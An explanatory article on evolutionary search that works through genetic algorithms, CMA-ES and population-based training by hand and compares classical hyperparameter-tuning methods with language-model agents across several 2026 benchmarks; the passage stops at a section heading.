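# Evolutionary search for tuning learning algorithms and designing circuits, and how far to trust what it finds

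## What evolutionary search is and what it is used for

Evolutionary search is a family of methods that improve a design by making varied copies of it, scoring the copies and building the next round from the better ones. The idea comes from biological evolution. Engineers use it mostly where they can measure how good a design is but cannot calculate how to make it better. Its established uses include tuning machine-learning systems and designing electronic circuits.

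One current system, AlphaEvolve, both tunes learning algorithms and designs circuits. A language model writes variations of a program, and automatic scoring selects among them. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system helped a neural network find workable solutions to a power-grid problem in over 88% of cases, up from 14%. AlphaEvolve also proposed a circuit that went into the silicon of Google's next TPUs, the company's own machine-learning chips. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, called the circuit "counterintuitive yet efficient". How far to trust such a design depends partly on how the search produced it.

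### The loop

Evolutionary search needs a way to write a design as data. A complete design is called a candidate, and the string of numbers, bits or code that encodes it is called its genotype. Mitchell (1995), in *Genetic Algorithms*, gives the example of a robot that must cross a room to an exit. Two bits can encode each move (forward, backward, left or right), so a string of 200 bits encodes a route of 100 moves.

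The search also needs a fitness function, the rule that turns a candidate's measured behaviour into a score. For the robot, the score rises as the distance between its final position and the exit shrinks. The program or apparatus that runs a candidate and computes its fitness is the evaluator. With these in place, the simple version that Mitchell describes runs as follows:

1. Generate a population, that is, a set of candidates, with random genotypes.
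2. Run every candidate in the evaluator and record its fitness.
3. Draw two parents at random, giving fitter candidates a higher chance. One candidate can become a parent several times.
4. With a fixed probability, apply crossover: cut both genotypes at the same random point and swap the parts beyond the cut. Otherwise copy the parents as they are. Then apply mutation, which flips each bit of the offspring with a small probability such as 0.001.
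5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the offspring are as numerous as the old population, put them in its place and return to step 2.

One pass through the loop is a generation, and a typical run has 50 to 500 of them or more.

The loop above discards all the parents, even if one of them was better than every offspring. Other versions let parents compete with their offspring for a place in the next generation, so the best design found so far always survives.

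Choosing the encoding needs as much care as choosing the score. Holland points out in *Genetic Algorithms* that a random change to the text of a FORTRAN program usually breaks it, and a search cannot build on changes that nearly always destroy the design.

### One generation by hand

The simplest fitness function in common use just counts the 1s in a bit string. Vié, Kleinnijenhuis and Farmer (2021), in *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms*, list it under the name Counting Ones. With eight bits the best possible genotype is 11111111, with a fitness of 8. Suppose that the random starting population has four candidates, whose fitnesses add up to 14:

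| Candidate | Genotype | Fitness | Chance in each draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 01100100 | 3 | 3/14, or 21% |
| B | 11010010 | 4 | 4/14, or 29% |
| C | 00001000 | 1 | 1/14, or 7% |
| D | 10110111 | 6 | 6/14, or 43% |

The first step is selection. Four draws with these chances might give D, B, D and A, so that the best candidate, D, becomes a parent twice and the worst drops out.

D and B form the first pair, and the random cut falls after the second bit. D splits into 10 and 110111, and B splits into 11 and 010010. Swapping the tails gives 10010010, with a fitness of 3, and 11110111, with a fitness of 7, which is higher than either parent's.

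The other pair, D and A, does not cross over, so the offspring start as copies. A mutation then flips the fifth bit of A's copy, changing 01100100 to 01101100 and raising its fitness from 3 to 4.

The new population is 10010010, 11110111, 10110111 and 01101100. Average fitness has risen from 3.5 to 5, and the best score from 6 to 7. Most of the gain in average fitness came from selection, which raised the total from 14 to 19 by choosing D twice and C not at all. Crossover left the total unchanged, since it only moves 1s between strings, but it gathered seven of them in one candidate. Mutation added a single 1 in the fifth position, where only C had one before. Without it, crossover among the remaining candidates could never have produced 11111111. Holland describes mutation as insurance against a population so uniform that it can no longer improve.

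Crossover can also break up a good combination. Holland calculates that a random cut in a string of six bits separates two neighbouring bits one time in five, but always separates the first bit from the last. Placing settings that depend on one another close together in the genotype therefore helps preserve good combinations.

### Origins

The method has several independent origins. Beyer and Schwefel (2002), in *Evolution strategies*, date the German school's decisive experiment to June 1964, when students at the Technical University of Berlin put a jointed plate in a wind tunnel and searched for the shape with the least drag. They changed all the variables at once, mostly slightly and at random, and kept the new setting unless it was worse. Rechenberg (2000), one of the students, recalls that the plate started as a zigzag and was practically flat after 300 generations, and that later runs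 needed only 200. By the mid-1960s, Holland had developed the genetic algorithm at the University of Michigan. It works on bit strings and relies mainly on crossover. A third school, evolutionary programming, began in San Diego. The three groups worked separately for about 15 years. According to Eiben and Schoenauer, in *Evolutionary Computing*, researchers have regarded their methods as "dialects" of one technology since the early 1990s.

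### When the method suits a problem

Most machine learning instead improves a model using a gradient, which gives, for each number in the model, how fast and in which direction the error would change if that number moved slightly. The training program then shifts all the numbers a small step in the direction that reduces the error. A gradient is far more informative than a score, so there is usually little reason to do without one that is reliable and easy to compute. Evolutionary search suits problems where designs can be scored but the score has no usable gradient. Researchers call this black-box optimisation, and *Investigating the Interplay of Parameterization and Optimizer in Gradient-Free Topology Optimization* (2026) defines it by an objective "accessible only through evaluations".

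Hyperparameters, the settings of a learning algorithm that training itself does not adjust, usually fall into this class. One example is the learning rate, which sets how large a step the training program takes at each update. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, note that searching by hand becomes infeasible when there are many hyperparameters. A gradient may well exist, and the lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) calls using it the right first reaction. It explains that people seldom do so because the calculation has to cover the whole training process and takes more computation as the data grows. The usual practice is to train a model with one combination of settings, measure its error on data held back from training, and treat everything in between as a black box.

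Circuits also lack a usable gradient, because their settings are discrete. A field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, is a chip with a grid of small logic blocks and switchable wiring between them. Loading a string of bits into it sets what each block computes and which blocks connect, so one chip can become a great many different circuits. An evolutionary search can use that string directly as a genotype, but each bit is either 0 or 1, with no values in between over which to measure a slope.

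A gradient can be easy to compute but of little help. Mitchell uses the function f(x) = x + |sin(32x)|, for x between 0 and π, as a practice problem. Its graph has 32 humps, each higher than the one to its left. A procedure that only steps uphill will stop at the top of the hump it started on, which is probably not the highest. A population starts on many humps, and crossover and mutation can move offspring from one to another.

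Franceschi and colleagues treat population methods, which include evolutionary search, as one of several families of methods for tuning hyperparameters. One alternative is random search, which tries settings drawn at random. Another is Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next setting, an advantage when the budget allows few evaluations.

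### What it costs

Because evolutionary search works from scores alone, it needs many evaluations. A population of 100 that runs for 50 to 500 generations needs between 5,000 and 50,000. For Counting Ones, these take a moment. If each evaluation is a one-hour training run, they take between seven months and almost six years on a single machine. Candidates in the same generation do not depend on one another, so engineers can score them in parallel, which shortens the wait but does not reduce the total computing. Larger populations often need fewer generations, but Vié and colleagues warn that the computing needed to evaluate them can rise steeply.

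*Optimization of microwave components using machine learning and rapid sensitivity analysis* compares several methods on the same microwave circuit, with an objective in decibels for which lower is better. Particle swarm optimisation, a relative of evolutionary search in which candidates move towards the best positions found so far, reached an average of −25.2 with 500 simulations and −29.1 with 1,000. A gradient method needed only about 57 simulations but stopped at −10.7. Particle swarm's extra simulations produced a better circuit, but a method that fitted a fast statistical model to the simulations reached −30.2 with about 238.

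Evolutionary search can use a surrogate, a stand-in for the full simulation. *Survival of the Fastest* (2026), a Princeton thesis on radio-frequency chips, pairs a genetic algorithm with a surrogate because a full electromagnetic simulation of each layout takes too long.

Cost also tends to grow with the number of settings. An early analysis of the Berlin method, which Beyer and Schwefel summarise, found on two test functions that the expected progress per step is inversely proportional to the number of variables. Results of that kind led many researchers to assume that evolutionary search could never handle the billions of parameters in a large language model. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, showed that it can, at least for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a particular task. In each round they made 30 copies of the model, added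 random noise εₙ to all the parameters of copy n, and converted its score into a value Zₙ that says how far it lay above or below the average. They then updated the original parameters θ by the rule

θ ← θ + α · (1/N) · Σ Zₙεₙ

where N is the number of copies and α sets the size of the step. The model moves towards the noise that helped and away from the noise that hurt. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to hit a target, this raised the accuracy of one model with three billion parameters from 10.0% to 60.5%. The best reinforcement-learning run, which trains the model by rewarding its answers and uses gradients, reached 32.5%.

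A population of 30 is tiny compared with the 10,000 or more that earlier work used on much smaller models. It may be enough here because fine-tuning starts from a model that is already good. For pretraining, where a language model learns from scratch, *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) found that large populations were necessary.

### Surprise and three kinds of unpredictability

The wind-tunnel plate ended up flat, as anyone would have guessed. For its next well-known result, the Berlin group evolved a nozzle for hot water that turns partly to steam as it flows through. The nozzle's shape was the best then known, but Beyer and Schwefel call it "counterintuitively strange", and it took some time before anyone understood the physics that made it work.

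In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collect anecdotes from people who run such searches. They define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from what the experimenter expected based on intuition, past experience or a theoretical model. They point out that a program can surprise the person who wrote it, even though every step follows from its instructions, because the only way to know what many programs will do is to run them. They add that surprise is subjective, and that a result often looks obvious to people who hear the explanation first.

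How surprising a design is depends on the observer, so surprise is a weak guide to whether the design is safe to use. It is more useful to ask exactly what nobody could predict, and that question has three separate answers.

One uncertainty is which design the search will return. The starting genotypes, the choice of parents, the crossovers and the mutations all depend on chance. Mitchell notes that two runs with different random numbers will generally differ in detail, which is why researchers often report averages over many runs. This uncertainty does little harm by itself, since someone who needs a good nozzle can use the one they get even if another run would have produced a different one.

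Evolutionary search also doesn't explain how the design it returns works, because selection keeps whatever scores well. Holland presents this as a strength, since it lets people breed programs that solve problems even when nobody fully understands their structure. How much the missing explanation matters depends on what the genotype describes. An evolved learning rate is one number with a known role, but an evolved circuit may be a tangle of connections that no engineer would have drawn, and how it works can remain unclear long after tests have shown that it performs well.

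Finally, an evaluator tests each candidate in a limited set of conditions, and the score doesn't measure how the design will behave in any others. Settings tuned on one set of data may work badly on another. A chip configuration evolved to distinguish two audio tones worked less well on a second chip of the same model. An evolved "oscillator" proved to be a radio receiver that depended on signals from nearby equipment.

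Answering one of these questions can leave the others open. If fifty runs with different random numbers all return the same circuit, the next run will very likely return it too, but the circuit may still fail when the room gets warmer. Engineers can prove that a digital circuit's logic is correct for every input even if nobody can explain why the search produced that design.

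## Tuning a learning algorithm's settings before training

Hyperparameters have to be chosen before a training run starts, and few of them can be calculated in advance. An evolutionary search treats one complete set of values as a candidate and the trained model's error on held-back data as its fitness. Each training run, or trial, tests one candidate. The values normally stay fixed during the run, though some methods change them.

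### Setting up the search

Several decisions made before the search begins shape its result. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) had to make all of them when they tuned the training of a small language model with about 50 million parameters.

To keep their own preferences out of the choice of settings to search, they used a script that picked out every constant in the training program with a name in capital letters. This gave 14 hyperparameters: three numbers that set the shape of the network, two batch sizes (how much text the program processes at a time), four learning rates, the weight decay (a steady pull of the model's parameters towards zero), three numbers that shape the rise and fall of the learning rate, and a choice among six attention patterns. The ranges came from human judgement. For example, the network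 could have 4 to 24 layers. A search cannot find a good value outside its range, but a very wide range wastes trials in regions where nothing works.

A setting should be searched on a logarithmic scale if its effect depends on proportional rather than absolute changes. One of the learning rates, for example, ranged from 0.01 to 2.0. Fewer than 5% of values drawn evenly from that range fall below 0.1, even though going from 0.01 to 0.1 is the same tenfold change as going from 0.1 to 1. Drawing the logarithm evenly puts about 43% of the values below 0.1. Ferreira and colleagues used a logarithmic scale for all the learning rates, both batch sizes and one of the shape settings. They left the weight decay on an ordinary scale. Its range began at zero, which has no logarithm.

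The next choice is how much computing time to give each trial. They used five minutes on one GPU. The length of a trial affects which settings look best, because a value that helps only in a long run will lose in a short one. In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) took training programs that had won searches with ten-minute trials and ran them for an hour. One of them stayed ahead of the original program for about 51 minutes. But its learning rate had reached its minimum after about 27 minutes, and by the end of the hour the original program had the lower error.

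Some settings crash the run, often because the model needs more memory than the GPU has, but the search still has to score them. Ferreira and colleagues gave them a score of 100, where lower was better and working runs scored close to 1. A method that simply drops failed runs has no record of which settings to avoid. One version of LLAMBO, a method in the study, withheld failed trials from its model and ran out of memory in 61% of trials. The other version included them and ran out in 48%, though the two also differed in other ways.

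The choice of search method depends largely on how many trials the budget allows. A day fits 288 five-minute trials, or more if some crash early. Because chance affects the result of each search, judging a method takes several complete searches. Ferreira and colleagues ran three for each method. The best score among hundreds of noisy trials also tends to overstate how well its settings perform.

### How CMA-ES works

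The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, or CMA-ES, belongs to the family of methods that began with the Berlin wind-tunnel experiment. It does not carry candidates over from one generation to the next. Instead it stores the position and shape of a bell-shaped cloud, draws each generation from that cloud, and then moves and reshapes the cloud according to which draws did well. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, gives the rule for drawing a candidate x:

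x = m + σ · N(0, C)

Here m is the centre of the cloud, σ is its overall width, called the step size, and N(0, C) is a random draw from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero with covariance matrix C. For two settings, C is a two-by-two table. The numbers on its diagonal set the spread of each setting. The number off the diagonal tilts the cloud, so that high values of one setting tend to come with high or low values of the other. If C is the identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, the cloud is round.

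After the trials, CMA-ES ranks the candidates and moves the centre to a weighted average of the best ones:

m ← w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_μx_μ

The best candidate is x₁, the second best x₂, and so on down to x_μ, where μ is usually about half the population. The weights w are positive, add up to 1 and never give a worse candidate more than a better one. Taking the weighted average performs both selection and crossover. CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the scores, so giving a crashed run a score of 10 or 100 has the same effect, as long as every working run scores less.

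The third step reshapes the cloud. For each selected candidate, let y = (x − m)/σ be its step away from the old centre, measured in step sizes. *CMA-ES with Two-Point Step-Size Adaptation* (2008) writes the update as

C ← (1 − c₁ − c_μ) · C + c₁ · p pᵀ + c_μ · (w₁y₁y₁ᵀ + … + w_μy_μy_μᵀ)

The term y yᵀ is a table with the square of each entry of y on the diagonal and the product of each pair of entries off it. Adding it to C lengthens the cloud in the direction of y, which makes similar steps more likely in the next generation. The small constants c₁ and c_μ set how quickly new evidence replaces old. Hansen's current version also gives negative weights to the worse half of the candidates, which shortens the cloud in the directions that led to them.

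The vector p is the evolution path, a fading sum of the recent moves of the centre:

p ← (1 − c) · p + √(c(2 − c)μ_eff) · (m_new − m_old)/σ

The path fades at rate c, and μ_eff = 1/(w₁² + … + w_μ²) is the effective number of parents. A step and its exact opposite have the same table of products, so the other term, which uses only these products, cannot show whether the centre keeps moving one way or moves back and forth. The path shows the difference because repeated moves add up in it and opposite moves cancel.

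The last step adjusts σ, because C changes too slowly to control the overall width. CMA-ES keeps a second path, p_σ, which it builds in the same way after undoing the stretch and tilt of C. It then compares the length of this path with L, the average length that the path would have if selection were random:

σ ← σ · exp[(c_σ/d) · (|p_σ|/L − 1)]

Here c_σ is the fading rate of this second path and d is a damping constant close to 1. If the path is longer than L, successive moves point the same way and fewer, larger steps could have covered the same ground, so σ grows. If the path is shorter, the moves cancel out and σ shrinks.

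Reshaping the cloud is most useful when settings depend on one another. If a higher learning rate works only with a lower weight decay, the good combinations lie in a narrow diagonal valley, and most draws from a round cloud miss it. Once the cloud matches the shape of the valley, most draws land inside. According to Hansen, this can cut the number of evaluations by orders of magnitude on such problems. The search can still settle in a valley that is not the deepest, although larger populations make that less likely.

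### One generation of CMA-ES by hand

Suppose that a search has two settings, the base-10 logarithms of the learning rate and the weight decay. It starts at m = (−3, −1), which is a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1, with σ = 0.5 and C equal to the identity matrix. Four invented trials give these results:

| Candidate x | Learning rate | Weight decay | Loss | Step y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
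| (−3.4, −1.2) | 0.0004 | 0.063 | 3.10 | (−0.8, −0.4) |
| (−2.6, −0.9) | 0.0025 | 0.126 | 2.95 | (0.8, 0.2) |
| (−2.4, −1.3) | 0.0040 | 0.050 | 2.98 | (1.2, −0.6) |
| (−3.2, −0.5) | 0.0006 | 0.316 | 3.20 | (−0.4, 1.0) |

The second and third candidates have the lowest losses. With weights of ½ each, the new centre is their average, (−2.5, −1.1). That is a learning rate of about 0.0032, three times the old one, and a weight decay of about 0.079.

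For the covariance matrix, the two winning steps have the product tables

| Step | Learning rate squared | Weight decay squared | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| (1.2, −0.6) | 1.44 | 0.36 | −0.72 |
| Average | 1.04 | 0.20 | −0.28 |

If CMA-ES adopted this average as its new C, the cloud would be about three times as long as it is wide, on the evidence of only two trials. The constants c₁ and c_μ prevent that. The formulas in *CMA-ES with Two-Point Step-Size Adaptation* put them at about 0.155 and 0.056 for two settings and two equal parents. The path starts at zero, and a fading rate of c = 0.5 gives p = √1.5 · (1.0, −0.2), whose product table is 1.50, 0.06 and −0.30. The new entries of C are then

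- learning rate: 0.789 · 1 + 0.155 · 1.50 + 0.056 · 1.04 ≈ 1.08
- weight decay: 0.789 · 1 + 0.155 · 0.06 + 0.056 · 0.20 ≈ 0.81
- off the diagonal: 0.789 · 0 − 0.155 · 0.30 − 0.056 · 0.28 ≈ −0.06

The cloud has stretched along the learning rate and narrowed along the weight decay. The small negative off-diagonal entry tilts it by about 12 degrees, so higher learning rates are now paired slightly more often with lower weight decays. The cloud is about 17% longer than it is wide, and further generations that favour the same direction would stretch it more.

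CMA-ES measures the winners' steps from the old centre, while some related methods measure the winners' spread around their own average. In the example, the second approach would give the learning rate a variance of 0.04, because both winners have similar learning rates, and the search would shrink in the direction in which it was making progress. Hansen calls the choice of reference point the most important difference between CMA-ES and those methods, which are prone to stopping too early.

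With c_σ = 0.5 and d = 1, the path in this generation has length 1.249. This is close to L, which is 1.253 in two dimensions, so the step size σ stays at 0.50. If the next generation moved the centre by the same amount in the same direction, the path would grow to about 1.87 and σ to 0.64. If it moved the centre straight back, the path would shrink to about 0.62 and σ to 0.39.

### Random search, TPE and DEHB

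Random search ignores all earlier scores, so it is easy to run on many machines at once and is a useful baseline for measuring how much a more elaborate method adds.

The tree-structured Parzen estimator, or TPE, is a form of Bayesian optimisation. It divides the finished trials into a good group and the rest, estimates how each group's settings are distributed, and proposes values that are common in the good group and rare in the other. In the worked example, the good learning rates lie around 10^−2.5 and the others around 10^−3.3, so TPE would also move towards higher rates. TPE can handle a choice such as the attention pattern directly, because it can count how often each option occurs in a group without placing the options on a numerical scale. CMA-ES works with real numbers, so it is poorly suited to choices without a natural order.

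In their basic forms, these methods give every candidate a full trial, even one that is obviously failing. *DEHB* (Awad, Mallik and Hutter, 2021) saves much of the time this takes by combining two older methods. Differential evolution takes the difference between two parents, scales it, adds it to a third, and mixes the result with an existing candidate to make a new one. Hyperband gives many candidates a short training run and only the best of them a longer one.

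*MO-DEHB* (2023) illustrates the combination with training budgets of 3, 9 and 27 units. Nine candidates might train for 3 units each, the best three for 9 and the best one for 27. This takes 81 units in total, compared with 243 for training all nine for 27 units each. DEHB keeps a separate subpopulation at each budget. In the first round, it promotes the best candidates to the next budget, as Hyperband does. In later rounds, it breeds new candidates for the longer runs, using the best performers from the shorter runs as parents.

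Awad and colleagues report that DEHB was up to 1,000 times faster than random search. This speedup depends on short runs ranking candidate settings in roughly the same order as long runs. The hour-long runs by Chen and colleagues show that this is not guaranteed.

### A day of tuning on one small model

Ferreira and colleagues compared nine methods. Each had 24 hours of training time per search and started from the same configuration, which scored about 0.991 bits per byte, a measure of how well the model predicts unseen text (lower is better). Four methods were conventional, four relied on a language model, and one, called Centaur, combined a language model with CMA-ES. The main comparison used the open model Qwen3.5-27B, and the team repeated two of the methods with stronger models such as Claude Opus 4.6.

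| Method | Best score (average of three searches ± standard deviation) | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur, Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur, Qwen 27B | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Agent editing the code, Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC (Bayesian optimisation) | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Agent editing the code, Qwen 27B | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
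| LLAMBO, Qwen 27B | 0.9862 ± 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| Agent choosing the 14 settings, Qwen 27B | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

LLAMBO replaces the statistical model in Bayesian optimisation with a language model. The row gives the version closer to its original design, which included failed trials.

TPE improved on the starting configuration by nearly four times as much as random search did, and CMA-ES was not far behind. A single CMA-ES search on this problem could find an excellent configuration or a mediocre one. The best of the three searches reached 0.9741, the best single result in the main comparison, but the worst reached only 0.9829. The average for CMA-ES therefore has a standard error of about 0.002, which is larger than its distance from TPE, so the order of the two is uncertain.

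CMA-ES may simply have had too few trials. Hansen's rule of thumb is that the covariance matrix needs about n²/μ_eff generations to incorporate information from the selected steps, where n is the number of settings and μ_eff is about a quarter of the population. This is roughly 4n² trials, or 676 for the 13 numerical settings, and the searches averaged 336. The evolution path can identify one dominant direction much sooner, but a covariance matrix for 13 settings has 91 separate entries, and much of its shape probably still depended on chance in the early generations.

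The results only partly support Ferreira and colleagues' conclusion that avoiding memory failures mattered more than trying varied settings. SMAC ran out of memory more than twice as often as CMA-ES and still had a slightly better average. The agent that chose among the 14 settings almost never ran out of memory, yet it finished last. Its successive candidates were only about a tenth as far apart as those of CMA-ES, so it stayed near the starting configuration, which was safe but left little room for improvement.

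Letting the agents rewrite the training program helped them much more. With Opus 4.6, the code-editing agent came within 0.0002 of TPE, a negligible difference. The comparison leaves out the time the language models took to produce their proposals.

Centaur, which combines CMA-ES with a language model, produced the best average results. CMA-ES proposes a candidate for every trial. On 30% of trials, the language model receives that proposal along with CMA-ES's mean m, step size σ and covariance matrix C, the five best configurations and the last 20 trials, and it may replace the proposal. CMA-ES then updates itself from the result, whichever of the two proposed the candidate. In one trial, CMA-ES suggested batch sizes of 61 and 133,143. The language model changed them to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit the hardware, and also picked an attention pattern that needs less memory. That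 trial set a new best score for the search.

The reason the combination works is less clear. In the search that Ferreira and colleagues examined in detail, the language model supplied 32% of the trials but only 25% of the improvements, so its proposals were no more likely than those of CMA-ES to set a record. They may have helped by moving CMA-ES's search to a better region, where it then made further progress. Giving the language model more control did not generally help. When Qwen 27B took 80% of the trials, the average score fell back to 0.9902, worse than random search.

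### Results with newer models

All of these results come from one training problem, and other studies from the first half of 2026 reached differing conclusions. In *Greedy Is a Strong Default*, Li (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 read the diagnostics of each run, propose a change and keep it only if the score improved. When fine-tuning a small language model, this method reached an average accuracy of 92.4% after about 9 training runs, while TPE reached 92.2% after 20. On a tabular problem, it tied with CMA-ES using a third of the evaluations. On an image-recognition task, Claude averaged 85.2% accuracy and random search averaged 85.5%, but Claude needed about 8 trials instead of 30. None of Claude's proposals failed badly, compared with 60% of the random ones.

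An agent's advantage may come from starting with a sensible configuration rather than from its language model. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) tested this on tabular data by starting conventional search from the same default configuration. Conventional search caught up with the language model within a few evaluations and then overtook it. The model's own proposals added at most 0.4 percentage points in cross-validation and nothing measurable on fresh data.

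Language models outperformed conventional search methods in a July 2026 benchmark that allowed few trials. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 tasks built from published research code. Each method started with a baseline run and could then try five new configurations. A score of 0 matches the baseline, and 1 matches the result the original researchers reported. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.407 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.305. A variant of BOHB, which combines Hyperband with Bayesian optimisation, scored 0.018, random search −0.034 and TPE −0.113.

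The experiment's design explains part of that gap. After five trials, a method that learns only from scores has almost nothing to learn from, while the agents also received the logs and a description of the task. Huai and colleagues also scored each method on the last configuration it tried, not the best one. This penalises any method that is still exploring at the end, although in practice its user would keep the best result. The agents did use the feedback, though. When Qwen3-32B was no longer given the results of its own trials, its score fell from 0.148 to 0.052.

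In the same month, Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*, tested a different division of labour. Their agent, Sara, decides each trial itself but can ask a Bayesian optimiser for predictions and suggestions, narrow the ranges or override the advice. They compared it with several other methods on LCBench, a public benchmark for tuning neural networks. The table gives the median gap to the best possible result over ten searches, so lower is better:

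| Method | Airlines | Covertype | Dionis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread samples (Sobol) | 2.29 | 10.40 | 12.52 |
| Ax (standard Bayesian optimisation) | 1.30 | 3.63 | 3.01 |
| LLAMBO, Opus 4.8 | 1.21 | 3.38 | 4.95 |
| Centaur, Opus 4.8 | 2.78 | 9.36 | 15.57 |
| Sara, Opus 4.8 | 1.21 | 3.50 | 2.60 |
| Sara, GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 3.41 | 2.42 |

Centaur, the winner in March, did worse here on two of the three data sets than sampling that ignores the scores. Brunzema and colleagues suggest that it adapts too late, because it runs CMA-ES alone during a warm-up period and then calls the language model only at a fixed rate. Sara can use the language model's prior knowledge from the first trial onward. Without a description of the task, Sara lost that advantage and performed about as well as Ax.

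Public benchmarks may also overstate how well language models perform if the benchmarks were in the models' training data. When Brunzema and colleagues removed Sara's optimiser, the agent recognised some standard test functions from the results alone, even though the researchers had renamed the settings and moved the optimum. On randomly generated functions with 12 or 16 settings, which cannot have appeared in any training data, the optimiser gave Sara a clear advantage.

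Another July study, *Better Together, in the Right Order* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026), reversed the usual order by running a lightweight conventional method before the language model. It covered 105 software-engineering tasks, most of them outside machine learning, and allowed 20 evaluations per search. The conventional method used the first ten and the language model used the rest. This combination was among the best methods on 85% of the tasks, compared with 75% for the language model alone, and it used about 30% fewer tokens.

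The October benchmark by Chen and colleagues lets agents rewrite the whole training program. It has nine targets, such as the smallest model or the shortest training time that still reaches a set quality, with 100 experiments for each. It compared six kinds of research agent, all running on Claude Opus 5, with TPE, which could change only a fixed list of settings. TPE came last, with an Elo rating (a score based on pairwise comparisons) of 1039, while the agents' ratings ranged from 1350 to 1729. In the search for the smallest model, TPE cut the number of parameters from 50.3 million to 26.4 million, and the best agent cut it to 13.2 million.

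This result shows how much a fixed list of settings can exclude, but it does not show that TPE is bad at choosing settings. For example, the agents could share one layer's parameters across the whole depth of the network, and no value on TPE's list would have done that. Elaborate ways of organising the agents brought no consistent benefit. A simple procedure that tried one change at a time and kept the improvements came second with both Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

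### Choosing a method now

When only a few trials are possible, the first priority is a good starting configuration. A language model can then add knowledge of the task. This knowledge made a negligible difference on the tabular data, but on the research code of AgentHPOBench, language-model agents did far better than conventional search. Those agents ran on Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, which are older than the Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra used in the October benchmark.

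For searches with hundreds of short trials and fixed ranges, the March comparison is still the most direct evidence, where TPE and CMA-ES beat every agent confined to the same 14 settings. None of the four benchmarks from July to October repeats that comparison at full length with newer models, and none tests CMA-ES on its own. CMA-ES therefore remains a sound choice for numerical settings when many trials can run in parallel, but there is no good evidence that it beats TPE, and its results on the small language model varied more from search to search.

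Pairing a language model with a numerical optimiser has the best record overall, although Centaur's failure on LCBench shows that the results depend on how the work is divided between them. Someone who is also free to change the training program has less reason to tune only its settings, since the largest gains in the October benchmark came from agents that rewrote the code.

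## Changing the settings while the model trains

A setting that works well early in training can work badly later. A high learning rate lets a new model improve quickly, but near a good solution the same large steps keep overshooting it, so engineers usually lower the rate as training goes on. In reinforcement learning the problem also changes, because an agent that has learned to walk meets situations it never reached when it kept falling over.

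A schedule is a plan for changing a setting during the run. Ten stages with five possible values each already give almost ten million schedules, which is too many to search in advance. Most engineers therefore hold a setting constant or choose a simple curve and tune its shape, as Ferreira and colleagues did with three of their 14 hyperparameters.

*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example of how keeping a setting fixed can limit a model's score. The model has two parameters, θ₀ and θ₁, which both start at 0.9, and its score is 1.2 − θ₀² − θ₁². One setting makes training reduce only θ₀, and another makes it reduce only θ₁. A run that keeps either setting throughout ends with one parameter at 0 and the other still at 0.9, for a score of 0.39, while a run that uses both in turn can bring both parameters to 0 and score 1.2.

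### How population-based training works

Population-based training, or PBT, is the method that Jaderberg and his colleagues at DeepMind introduced in that paper. It builds a schedule in the time of a single training run. A common version works as follows:

1. Start a population of models with different random weights (the parameters that training adjusts) and different hyperparameters, and train them in parallel.
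2. After a fixed number of training steps, score every model, for example by its accuracy on held-back data.
3. Replace each model in the bottom 20% with a copy of a random model from the top 20%, including its weights and hyperparameters.
4. Mutate the copied hyperparameters by multiplying each one by 0.8 or 1.2 at random.
5. Continue training from the copied weights and return to step 2.

CMA-ES and the other methods for fixed settings usually train a new model from scratch for each candidate set of settings. Population-based training (PBT) tries new settings on partly trained models, so with one machine per model, the whole search takes about as long as one training run.

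With 40 agents learning to play in 3D mazes, PBT reached an average score of 106% of human performance, compared with 93% for a random search that used as many agents. In English-to-German translation, it reached a test score of 22.65, compared with 22.30 for a baseline whose schedule had been tuned extensively by hand and by Bayesian optimisation. To test whether PBT had simply found better fixed values, Jaderberg and colleagues trained maze agents with the settings it had reached by the end of its run. These agents did worse than the ones whose settings had changed during training.

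### Two rounds by hand

Suppose that four models tune only their learning rate. After every 1,000 steps, the worst copies the best. The accuracies are invented:

| Member | Rate in round 1 | Accuracy | Rate in round 2 | Accuracy | Rate in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.100 | 31% | 0.100 | 44% | 0.032 (copy of D) |
| B | 0.050 | 42% | 0.050 | 53% | 0.050 |
| C | 0.020 | 38% | 0.020 | 50% | 0.020 |
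| D | 0.005 | 24% | 0.040 (copy of B) | 56% | 0.040 |

After round 1, D is the worst and B the best. D copies B's weights, so it starts round 2 at 42% accuracy instead of 24%. It also copies B's learning rate of 0.050, which a mutation multiplies by 0.8 to give 0.040. After round 2, D is the best and A the worst. A copies D's weights and learning rate, and another mutation lowers the rate to 0.032.

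The model now in place A has trained for 1,000 steps at 0.050 and 1,000 at 0.040, and it continues at 0.032. The survival of some copies over others produced this falling schedule, which nobody designed, and the model has already been trained with it.

### Greediness

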